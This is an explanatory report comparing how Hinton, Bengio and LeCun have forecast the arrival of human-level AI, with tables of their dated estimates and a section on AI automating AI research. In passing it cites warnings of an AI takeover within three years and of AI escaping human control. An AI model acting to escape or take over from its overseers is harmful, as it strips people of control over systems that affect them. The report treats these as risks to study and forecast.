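# Hinton, Bengio and LeCun on how soon human-level AI will arrive

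## The three researchers and what they mean by human-level AI

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. In deep learning, a programmer builds a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, that learns the rules for a task from examples instead of having them written out. The three won for breakthroughs that "have made deep neural networks a critical component of computing", according to the citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). Since 2023 they have disagreed in public about how soon machines will match human intelligence, and about whether today's methods will lead there.

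They have known each other for decades. LeCun did postdoctoral research under Hinton and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, according to GeekWire. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics (Nobel Prize, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*). Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had spoken out a few weeks before Hinton left, and told TIME that the two had reached much the same conclusion without talking to each other. He then turned to safety research and chaired an international scientific report on AI safety. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million to build a safe "non-agentic" AI that would help check other companies' systems, according to Fortune (2025). LeCun, a professor at New York University, was for years chief AI scientist at Facebook, later Meta, but has since left for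 his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI's risks.

### Large language models

Most of the argument about timing concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. An LLM is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, software feeds it passages from an enormous collection of text, checks what probability it gave to the piece that came next, and adjusts billions of internal numbers so that it would do slightly better on the same passage. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network gave the right piece a 50% chance, the error is about 0.69. If it gave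 only 1%, the error is about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors. TIME traces the foundations of modern language models to Bengio's 2003 work, which showed that neural networks could learn the patterns of language by predicting the next word.

After this stage, a network can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. They also give it problems whose answers can be checked, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. Finally, they connect it to tools like a web browser so it can carry out tasks that take many steps. People in the field call such a system an agent.

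### Human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence

Human-level AI is AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. The industry usually calls roughly the same threshold artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. A chess program that beats the world champion meets none of these definitions, because it can only play chess.

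This definition leaves details open. "Matches people" could mean matching an average adult or the best specialist, and "the full range" could mean most tasks or every one of them. Hinton called AGI "a serious, though ill-defined, concept" in an April 2024 article that Fortune (2024) and Fast Company Middle East both ran. He used the term there to mean AI that is "at least as good as humans at nearly all of ..." they do, and he preferred "superintelligence" for AGIs that are better than humans.

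Bengio has used several definitions of human-level AI. A June 2024 slide in *Catastrophic AI risks and the governance of AGI projects* (Bengio, 2024) equates AGI with "human-level AI or more on most tasks". A blog post from about the same time, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, sets a much higher bar. It requires a system "as good as, or better than, a human expert for basically any cognitive task", and explicitly excludes problems that require physical action. A system could meet the slide's definition years before it met the blog post's.

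In 2025 Bengio also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with Hendrycks, Song and colleagues. The paper defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled in mental tasks as a well-educated adult, and tries to measure how close AI systems are to it. It takes ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and perception, gives each a weight of 10%, and tests AI systems with adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give people. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the totals are now less useful than the profile, which was strong on knowledge and very weak on storing new long-term memories. The total can also mislead because the weights are equal. A system that was perfect in nine abilities but had no long-term memory would score 90%, though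 few employers would consider it nearly as capable as a human colleague.

### Different questions

Hinton usually forecasts when machines will become smarter than people. In May 2023 he spoke of "digital intelligence overtaking us", as quoted in The Next Web's *When will AGI arrive?* (2023), and by 2026 he was speaking of "beings", as Fortune (2026) reported. Taken literally, overtaking humans happens later than matching them. Bengio sometimes forecasts human-level AI and sometimes "superhuman" AI, which he defines in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* as AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks.

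Neither seems to think the difference between human-level and superhuman AI matters much. Their reason is an argument that Bengio credits to Hinton in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, that a machine built on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically end up superhuman, because computers calculate exactly and can share what they learn far faster than people can talk. If that is right, superhuman AI would arrive soon after human-level AI, and a forecast for one is nearly a forecast for the other. Anyone who doubts the argument has to treat the two forecasts separately.

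Like Bengio, LeCun prefers "human-level intelligence" to "AGI", but he compares AI with everything a person or an animal can do, including moving around the physical world. He regularly uses a cat as the benchmark, which stands for understanding how objects move, planning a jump, and coping with an unfamiliar room. These are not weaker versions of the skills an exam measures, since a cat can't read. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* notes that he is well known for arguing that LLMs cannot reach even a cat's intelligence, and quotes a 2025 interview in which he ruled out getting to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs".

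LeCun also objects to the word "general" itself. He makes this case most fully with three co-authors in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution made humans specialists in the skills that survival required, and that people feel general only because they cannot see what they are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary programs beat him easily, so in their view he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik makes a similar claim in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."

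Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense that matters, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They seem right, but this weakens a forecast less than one might expect, because Hinton and Bengio compare machines with people, not with all possible problems. One can drop the word "general" and still ask when a machine will match a well-educated adult.

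Goldfeder and colleagues also object to Hassabis's definition of AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can, partly because "cognitive" seems to exclude physical tasks such as walking. The same objection applies to Bengio's blog post, which excludes physical tasks on purpose. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill in useful skills that humans lack. They would measure it by how fast a system learns a new task, so answers that a model already had from its training would count for little. A predicted date for this kind of AI would therefore again refer to a different event.

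### Kinds of time statement

The forecasts differ in form as well as in subject. In June 2023, Bengio gave a range of years for superhuman intelligence as a 95% confidence interval, and in August he gave the same range for human-level AI with 90% confidence. A 90% range leaves a 10% chance that the event falls outside it, but doesn't specify how that 10% is split between sooner, later and never. It also doesn't give a most likely year, so the midpoint is not a prediction.

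Hinton also gave a range in May 2023, but "without much confidence". Although the numbers may look the same, he attached no odds to them, so nobody can say how surprised he should be if they turn out wrong. TIME later merged the two men's ranges into a single estimate for AI that "outperforms humans at all tasks", a stricter standard than either had described.

LeCun tends to say that human-level AI will take "at least" a certain number of years. Its early arrival would prove him wrong, but he sets no upper limit, so even a delay of a century would be consistent with his statement. Comparing this minimum with the middle of someone else's range makes him sound more definite than he was.

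Some statements that look like forecasts of human-level AI are about danger, such as how long it will be until people lose control of AI. The two events need not coincide, since people could lose control of a system that is still worse than they are at many things, or keep control of one that has passed human level. Bengio makes the first point in the FAQ, where he writes that an AI need not be completely general to become a major threat. In Fortune's October 2025 report, he likewise predicts when major risks might start to appear, rather than when machines will match people.

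The other kind gives the time left to prepare. One example is a paper that Hinton and Bengio signed with scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. Stan (2026) took the headline *The window for action may close* from its warning. Another is Hinton's interview of October 6, 2026, where he spoke of how long governments have to set up regulation and safety testing, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). The time left to prepare is shorter than the time until human-level AI arrives, because laws and treaties take years to put in place. If, to use invented numbers, human-level AI were ten years away and a working treaty took eight years, governments would have two years to begin, so "two years left" and "ten years away" would express the same forecast.

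Headlines often swap one kind of time estimate for another. In September 2026 the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi published *AI-യെ നിയന്ത്രണ വിധേയമാക്കണോ?*, an article on Hinton's warning to US lawmakers. Its headline presents a span of time as politicians' deadline for bringing AI under control, while the web page's title presents it as the time until AI escapes control.

A Danish case from November 2026 is worse. The tabloid B.T. ran a headline saying that a Nobel-winning professor warns AI will kill us in three years. In the article, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, Sanganee (2026) quotes Hinton as having had a longer period in mind and being frightened by the shorter one that Paul Christiano had given in a lecture. Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who developed the method of training models on people's ratings. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported from the lectures in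 Toronto that Christiano's three-year figure came with a "high risk" of an AI takeover. The headline presented this risk as a warning from Hinton that AI would certainly kill us. It left out Hinton's own longer period, which was about machines becoming smarter than people.

Leaving out a probability does similar harm but is harder to notice. Analytics India Magazine's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years* rests on a statement in which Hinton gave a 50% chance, which leaves an equal chance that the predicted event won't happen by the given date.

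### A hard case: the exchange of July 2026

In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, said that AI had passed a common-sense notion of AGI for problems that can be solved on paper. LeCun answered that no robot is nearly as smart as a house cat.

Both can be right, because the same models meet one standard and fail the other. A definition like Bengio's leaves out physical action, which is what a cat does well, so the comparison with a cat is irrelevant to it. Under LeCun's standard, a system that cannot match an animal at handling the physical world has not matched a human being, whatever it can do in mathematics.

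Wilson's claim is also narrower than it may sound, because "on paper" covers a great deal of mental work but leaves out remembering what happened at the office last month, following a conversation by ear, and learning a job by doing it. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that in the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 was already near human level on knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, but far below it on speed, memory, and visual and auditory processing. A model could therefore meet Wilson's standard and still fall short of the definition that Bengio co-signed, even with physical abilities set aside. It could also fall short of OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd, writing when GPT-5.4 was a recent model, read this as requiring that one would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job,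 and judged it clearly unmet.

There is still disagreement about why robots lag. The essay *AGI is Here* concedes that Claude and ChatGPT cannot make a peanut butter sandwich, but attributes this mostly to the equipment around the models, and expects that some advances in robotics and a few weeks of work would fix it. Bengio granted in 2024 that robotics was well behind, but argued that an AI with the skills of a robotics researcher would help it catch up faster. Both treat physical skill as something that will follow the mental achievement after a delay. LeCun takes the gap as evidence that the mental achievement is itself incomplete, because the models lack an understanding of the physical world that even a cat has. A better robot body would help to test these views. If today's models, once installed in one, learned an unfamiliar household chore about as quickly as a person does, that would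 be strong evidence against LeCun's view.

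## Hinton and Bengio: from decades to 5 to 20 years

Before 2023, neither Hinton nor Bengio thought that human-level AI was close. Hinton expected AI to surpass people in 30 to 50 years, according to 立平坐看云起 (2026), in *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者*. Bengio recalls on his blog that he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", and therefore assumed it would work quite differently from the systems in his laboratory. In the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, both men revised their estimates to 5 to 20 years.

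### The dated estimates

In May 2023, Hinton predicted that digital intelligence would overtake people in 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". Bengio gave the same range twice that summer. It was his 95% interval for superhuman AI in his FAQ of June 24, and his 90% interval for human-level AI in an August blog post. Accounts that give the 95% figure quote him correctly, but that figure is for superhuman AI, a higher threshold than human-level AI.

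Together, Bengio's two statements imply at least a 5% chance that human-level AI arrives before 2028. Superhuman AI cannot arrive before human-level AI, so if there is at most a 5% chance that superhuman AI takes more than 20 years, the same limit applies to human-level AI. The August post leaves a 10% chance outside the range of 5 to 20 years, so at least 5% must fall before the fifth year, 2028. He probably didn't choose the numbers that carefully, but he did take the early possibility seriously, asking in the August post what would follow if it really were "just a few years".

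On July 25, between the two posts, Bengio testified before a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) defined human-level AI as "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks". He had once thought a few decades to a century was a plausible timeline, but now thought it was "a few years to a couple of decades". He gave no probability for this range. Arrival within five years worried him most, because scientists and regulators would probably need much longer to prepare.

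Bengio also told the senators that "us three", meaning Hinton, LeCun and himself, had revised their estimates. This matches the public record for Hinton, but LeCun's own statements are better evidence of what LeCun believed than a colleague's summary.

Hinton gave his next estimate on CBS in April 2025, when he said 4 to 19 years. Both figures were a year lower than in his 2023 estimate of 5 to 20 years, but two years had passed, so the window moved a year later, from 2028–2043 to 2029–2044. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that August, he went back to 5 to 20 years, which gives 2030 to 2045.

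This doesn't show that he had become more cautious. A range 15 years wide, offered without much confidence, is too broad to reveal a change of a year or two, and he could have come to think the early years more likely without moving either end. But the ranges alone don't support the claim that his timeline shortened between 2023 and 2025.

There is a better case that his forecast moved in 2026. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he conceded that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, Field reported, but he gave no number. Before an informal European summit in Dublin on November 13, he said he had been telling people until then that machines would become smarter than us, maybe within 10 years, according to Sanganee. Ten years from 2026 is 2036, well inside his earlier windows. The new wording omits the years after the tenth, which made up two thirds of his old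 range, but "maybe" leaves open how likely he thinks it is to happen within ten years.

| Date | Who | Estimate | What would arrive | Confidence | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hinton | 5 to 20 years | AI that overtakes people | "without much confidence" | 2028 to 2043 |
| June 2023 | Bengio | 5 to 20 years | Superhuman AI | 95% | 2028 to 2043 |
| July 2023 | Bengio | A few years to a couple of decades | AI at or above human level on most cognitive tasks | "plausible" | Up to about 2043 |
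| August 2023 | Bengio | 5 to 20 years | Human-level AI | 90% | 2028 to 2043 |
| April 2025 | Hinton | 4 to 19 years | AI that overtakes people | None given | 2029 to 2044 |
| August 2025 | Hinton | 5 to 20 years | Human-level AI | None given | 2030 to 2045 |
| November 2026 | Hinton | Within 10 years | AI smarter than people | "maybe" | By 2036 |

Hinton and Bengio gave the same range in 2023, 5 to 20 years, but Bengio was more confident that human-level AI would arrive within 20 years. He put the chance at 90% or more, while Hinton put it at 50% in the statement behind Analytics India Magazine's headline about a 20-year timeline. The difference matters for planning, because Hinton's estimate leaves a 50% chance that human-level AI will take longer than 20 years, compared with at most 10% on Bengio's.

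Retellings also tend to omit the later end of the range. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* says both men expect superintelligence "in as little as five years". This fairly describes the earliest date they considered likely, but a reader could easily mistake it for the date they expect.

The shortest numbers linked to Hinton in late 2026 came from Paul Christiano. They include the three-year takeover warning in Toronto and the 18-month figure that frightened Hinton before the Dublin summit. Christiano also saw meaningful risks within six to 12 months. Hinton did not adopt any of these numbers, and they are not his estimates of when human-level AI will arrive.

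When Hinton said "one or two years" in his October 6 interview, he meant the time left to prepare rules and safety tests. According to 虎嗅网, this estimate depended on models continuing to improve quickly and on AI beginning to help develop its successors. The following month he told the Guardian that humanity would find out within a decade, if not sooner, whether it can manage AI's risks (Williams, 2026, *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence*). The 2027 in that headline refers to an accident, such as a temporary power grid failure, that would not require human-level AI.

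### Hinton's argument from digital computers

For most of his career, Hinton believed that the brain was better than any machine he could build. In early 2023, he came to suspect that digital intelligence might already be a better form of intelligence than the brain's, only on a smaller scale. His argument begins with how neural networks learn.

A network's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Because the weights are stored digitally, engineers can copy them exactly and run the same network on thousands of machines. Each copy is trained on different text and computes how its weights should change. The machines then average those changes and apply the result to every copy. If a thousand copies are each trained on a thousand different books, every copy learns from all one million books.

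People can't do this, because no two brains are wired the same way. A change in one person's connections would be meaningless in another person's brain, so people have to put what they know into words. Bengio gives the capacity of speech as 39 bits per second. At that rate, sending a network of a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, would take about 13,000 years. A data-center link carrying 400 gigabits per second would take 40 seconds. Bengio also says in his testimony that ChatGPT absorbed a large part of the internet's text in a few months, which would take a person tens of thousands of lifetimes to read.

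Hinton's second point is about backpropagation, the procedure that works backward from an error to calculate how the weight of each connection should change. The brain has around 100 trillion connections. In 2023 Hinton estimated that the largest language models had a trillion at most, yet they held far more facts than any one person does. He concluded that backpropagation might store knowledge in connections more efficiently than whatever method the brain uses.

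This comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how many weights equal one biological connection, and much of the brain handles seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, which a count of facts would not measure. The models also needed vastly more text than a person reads. They may be better than brains at storing information but worse at learning something new from a few examples.

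The point about copying is sound, but it doesn't help much in predicting dates. Computers could copy weights exactly in the 1980s, so this cannot be what changed in 2023. The argument only covers what follows once AI works on the same principles as human intelligence. Whether that happens soon depends on how many of those principles researchers already know. Bengio told the Senate that Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably known, whereas he and LeCun thought that some aspects of reasoning were still missing. Hinton's short forecast depends heavily on his view that the ingredients are probably known. According to 立平坐看云起, he was persuaded by how well the models performed, including their ability to explain jokes and reason through several steps. LeCun disputes how much understanding such performances show.

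### Bengio's argument from System 2

Bengio thought human-level AI was far off because, in his view, deep learning lacked the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call System 2. He believed it had largely mastered System 1, which is fast, intuitive thought, and he had been trying for almost a decade to add System 2.

He first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures. He found cases where it gave incoherent answers, which seemed to confirm that System 2 was still a long way off. Within a month or two he was more impressed. The best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and in most cases they could produce at least "the appearance of reasoning". When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, he saw clear progress on System 2 abilities. As far as he could tell, GPT-4's basic design had not changed, and the improvement came from more computing power, longer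 training, and more or better data.

By then he had also been working for over two years on a new way to train large networks that might close the gap, so his forecast did not depend on scaling alone. Companies might reach human-level AI by making existing systems bigger, or researchers might find the missing piece. He told the Senate that researchers could be close to a breakthrough.

Each route had a weakness. The first is weak because a model trained on enormous amounts of human text has seen many worked arguments and may reproduce their form, giving what Bengio called "the appearance of reasoning", without being able to construct a new one. Better answers from a bigger model so don't prove that it has acquired the missing ability, and Bengio acknowledged that several of his own papers had argued that scaling would not supply it. The second route relied on a researcher's hopes for his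 own unfinished project, which are poor evidence about when anyone will finish it.

Later developments support his conclusion better than they support either route as he described it. Developers began to train models on problems with checkable answers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), which Bengio and Hinton co-signed, cites this kind of work as an example of "novel paradigms in AI". So reasoning did improve quickly, but through a new stage of training as well as greater scale, and developers kept using large language models. It is less clear how far the method extends to subjects where answers can't be checked quickly. The paper mentions biology, where progress may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

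### The automation of AI research

The same paper adds a reason for short timelines that Hinton and Bengio now share. Its more than 20 authors, who also include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed in a personal capacity, Stan reported. They argue that AI systems are on track to do most AI research within a few years. If so, each generation of AI would help build the next, and progress that now takes years might take months or less. They call this an intelligence explosion.

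Their most striking figure is Anthropic's estimate that AI systems completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Anthropic is measuring its own work, and the result depends on what it counts as high-level supervision. The estimate is still more informative than the better-known figures about code, because a company can evidently hand over most of its programming well before it can hand over its research. AI systems were writing over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May, only two months after they had completed 1% of the research work largely on their own.

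OpenAI's figures also show rapid progress, but success rates vary widely by task. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which covers OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

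That unevenness matters because the slowest steps limit the whole process. If AI makes half of a research project ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project still takes 55% as long as before. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI also needed at least one human intervention, Fortune (2026) reported in September.

Hinton has seen this himself on a small scale. According to 虎嗅网, he said in the October interview that he had discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes. The same work would once have taken about a week. He still had to choose the problem and decide what the results meant.

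Chan and colleagues write that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to automate research projects lasting months. They base this on measurements by METR, an organization that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months.

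The result depends heavily on which pace continues. Suppose AI could complete tasks of one working day in September 2026. If that length doubled every three months, it would double seven times by June 2028 and reach 128 working days, or about six months of work. If it doubled every seven months, it would double three times and reach eight working days. METR's usual measure also requires AI to succeed only half the time, which is less than most employers would mean by automation. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also "getting harder to measure".

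Whether automated research would then speed itself up depends on two opposing effects. Better software provides more and better automated researchers, but each further discovery is harder to make than the last. Chan and colleagues model this as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ describes how much extra labor helps, and β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

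They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half. But the 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend below r = 1, where progress would slow down. The estimates also come from years in which computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more hardware.

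The calculation also ignores other limits, such as training time. The third doubling would take about two and a half months and the ninth about two weeks, but a large training run can now take three months or more. To keep up that pace, developers would have to make training much shorter or keep improving models they had already trained. Chan and colleagues consider both possible but don't know how far either can go. They also judge that productivity gains so far have been too small to start an intelligence explosion.

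Mid-2028 is therefore not a new forecast of human-level AI from Hinton or Bengio. AI research may be one of the first kinds of work that machines take over, because it happens on computers and its results are often easy to test. The authors allow that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so generally, and could surpass scientists in some areas while remaining worse than people at handling physical objects. Automated research would bring human-level AI forward only if it also solved those remaining problems, including any that require slow experiments in the physical world.

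## LeCun's estimates, set beside the other two

LeCun began with about the same estimate as Hinton and Bengio. In April 2017, when he directed AI research at Facebook, he thought researchers were still decades away from machines that match human intelligence, as Castellanos reported in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (2017). He has since given shorter estimates, but only some are for human-level AI. Others are for a new architecture, which would be only a step toward it.

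### What he said in 2023

LeCun's statements in 2023 were less definite than the summary "decades away" suggests. In June he said AI might surpass human intelligence in years, if not decades, according to Tech Newsday's *AI godfather refute fears of AI world dominance* (2023). In December, CNBC's *Meta’s AI chief doesn’t think AI super intelligence is coming anytime soon* reported that he considered current systems decades away from some semblance of sentience and common sense. This is a reporter's paraphrase, and it concerns how far existing systems fell short. LeCun then wrote on LinkedIn that by "not any time soon" he meant "clearly not in the next 5 years", according to TechSpot's *Meta AI chief doubts AI super intelligence is coming "any time soon"*. He also expected AI at the level of a cat or a dog to come years before human-level AI, but gave no date for it.

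These statements offer little support for Bengio's claim, in Senate testimony that July, that all three men had shortened their estimates. LeCun addressed a different Senate committee eight weeks later. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he agreed that LLMs had surprised people in the field, including himself, but he gave no date and called even the most powerful systems "quite far from approximating human intelligence". He pointed out that a child readily learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which no domestic robot could do.

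The strongest evidence for Bengio's claim is that reporters gave LeCun's estimate as "decades" in 2017 and "years, if not decades" by June 2023. But both phrases are the reporters' wording, and the second still allows for decades. Bengio may have known more from private conversations, but LeCun's public estimate changed much less than Bengio's own.

### Shorter numbers from 2024

In March 2024, LeCun said that systems able to learn, plan and adapt the way the human brain can would take "at least a decade and probably much more", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. In another 2024 statement, quoted in AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", but could take much longer because the distribution had "a long tail". On the podcast *Into the Impossible* that December,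 he put AGI at least five to six years away, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews.

This is the clearest case of LeCun shortening his estimate. In March the earliest date he allowed was 2034, and by the end of December it was late 2029 or 2030. In his statement between March and December, he still allowed for a long delay.

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted "a new paradigm for AI architectures" within three to five years. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he distinguished this from human-level AI, which he said would not arrive within two years, contrary to some people's claims. He also said LLMs had a shelf life of three to five years, and that within five years nobody in their right mind would use them as the central component of an AI system. That five-year period ends in January 2030. Nearly two years in, LLMs are still the central component of the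 agents that developers are using to automate research.

In 2026, LeCun's timeline sounded longer. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, the moderator asked whether the smartest mind humanity has ever known would appear "in our lifetime". LeCun answered that it might in the lifetime of some people in the room, but "possibly not in mine". He also said that "we're getting close" and that he could see the end of the tunnel, but again ruled out superintelligent systems within two years, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026).

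On April 1 he was more specific, saying that at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were "on a good path" to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying the task was almost certainly much harder than people think.

| Date | Statement | What it dates | Calendar years |
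|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Decades away | Human-level AI | About 2037 or later |
| June 2023 | Years, if not decades | AI that surpasses people | No clear limits |
| December 2023 | Not in the next 5 years | Human-level AI or superintelligence | After December 2028 |
| March 2024 | At least a decade, probably much more | AI that learns and plans like people | 2034 or later |
| 2024 | Several years if not a decade, with a long tail | Human-level AI | By about 2034, or much later |
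| December 2024 | At least 5 to 6 years | Human-level AI | Late 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
| January 2025 | 3 to 5 years | A new architecture | 2028 to 2030 |
| November 2025 | 5 to 10 years | Significant progress toward a new paradigm | 2030 to 2035 |
| February 2026 | Possibly not in his lifetime | The smartest mind ever | No clear limits |
| April 2026 | Not within 5 years, even at best | Human-level AI | After April 2031 |

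In both December 2023 and April 2026, LeCun ruled out human-level AI for the next five years. The end of that period moved from 2028 to 2031, much as Hinton's range did. The two statements are consistent, since human-level AI that arrives after 2031 also arrives after 2028.

LeCun's dates for a new architecture are harder to reconcile. In January 2025 he hoped to have one by 2030, but in November he spoke of "maybe" making significant progress toward one over the following five to ten years. He may have become less optimistic, or he may have meant his own first systems in January and a method that the whole field could adopt in November.

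### The conditions he attaches

At Davos, LeCun said his shorter estimate of three to five years would hold "if the plan that we're working on succeeds with the timetable that we hope". Even then, he said only that the resulting systems "may have some level of common sense" and may be able to learn how the world works by watching and interacting with it. Quoting this estimate as his date for human-level AI omits both the condition and whatever work remains after the new architecture exists.

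He described that work on Fridman's podcast. Researchers would need to give machines large memories, get them to reason and plan, and teach them to break a long plan into smaller ones. Then they would have to make all of this work together. He added that they would probably run into problems nobody had noticed yet.

This explains why he expects a long tail. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that human-level AI needs five advances and each has an 80% chance of being ready within ten years. If the chances are independent, there is only about a 33% chance that all five will be ready by then. In practice the advances are probably linked, because a machine that predicts the world well should also be able to plan more easily, so the true odds would be better than 33%. But a forecaster who looks at each problem separately, and finds each one likely to be solved, can still overestimate the chance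 that all of them will be solved in time.

LeCun's other reason is the record of failed predictions. He said in India that after each new approach to AI, people claimed that a computer would be the smartest entity on the planet within ten years, and that they had been wrong four or five times in 70 years. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into odds. It adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts, so five failures and no successes give the next such claim a one in seven chance, or about 14%. This low figure assumes that all the claims are equally good, but today's systems can pass a bar exam and write working software, which the systems behind the earlier claims could not.

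He has also insisted since at least 2024 that human-level AI is "not going to be an event". He expects the first systems with all the main features of human intelligence to be about as smart as a cat or a parrot, and researchers to improve them from there. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he again said that AI would advance gradually across many fields, according to the Korean news site iNews24.

Gradual progress makes a single date less meaningful, because machines will pass people at different skills in different years, but it can still be fast. Hinton and Bengio's co-authored paper describes an intelligence explosion that also has no single decisive moment. LeCun's forecast also depends on what he called "a few breakthroughs" in November 2025, and if one came early, the later steps could start sooner.

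In February 2026, ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* quoted LeCun as saying, "We will have superintelligence, no doubt. But not through LLMs."

### AMI Labs

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. His new company, AMI Labs, is building world models, which predict how the world will change after an action. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company plans to train them on video. LeCun is executive chairman and Alex LeBrun is chief executive.

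In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Samsung, DoNews reported. The deal valued AMI at $3.5 billion before the new money, so the investors received about 23% of the company. Three months earlier, AMI had been seeking €500 million.

AMI's funding is weaker evidence that investors are coming around to LeCun's point of view than Brown University's article suggests. In the same lecture, LeCun said that the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence. Even if the total were only $200 billion, AMI's funding would be about 0.5% of it. Investors can also back a company they expect to fail if the payoff from success would be large enough. And Nvidia sells chips to companies on both sides of the argument.

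LeCun's founding of AMI is better evidence of his own confidence. He now has a financial interest in LLMs being a dead end, which is a reason to read his newer statements with some care, but his view predates that interest. He had been working on AI for the physical world for about 15 years. New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026), which quotes his New York Times interview, says that AMI will continue research he began at Meta.

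The company's public schedule is vague. In India, LeCun called dealing with the real world "the big challenge for the next few years" and said this was the point of the company. He described the same approach at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July, arguing that a child learns more from watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from text. If the timetable he gave at Davos while at Meta still applies at AMI, the first systems of the new kind should work between 2028 and 2030. Failure to produce them by 2030 would count against his plan, but it wouldn't show that LLMs can reach human level.

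### One question to all three

On November 6, 2025, the Financial Times brought together six winners of the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering in London, including Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. The moderator asked how many years it would take machine intelligence to equal that of a human, "or even a clever animal like an octopus". The question offered two very different thresholds, so each man could choose which one to address.

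LeCun chose not to give a date for human-level AI. He said it would not be an event. His estimate of five to ten years was for progress toward a new paradigm, and he added that "it will take longer than we think".

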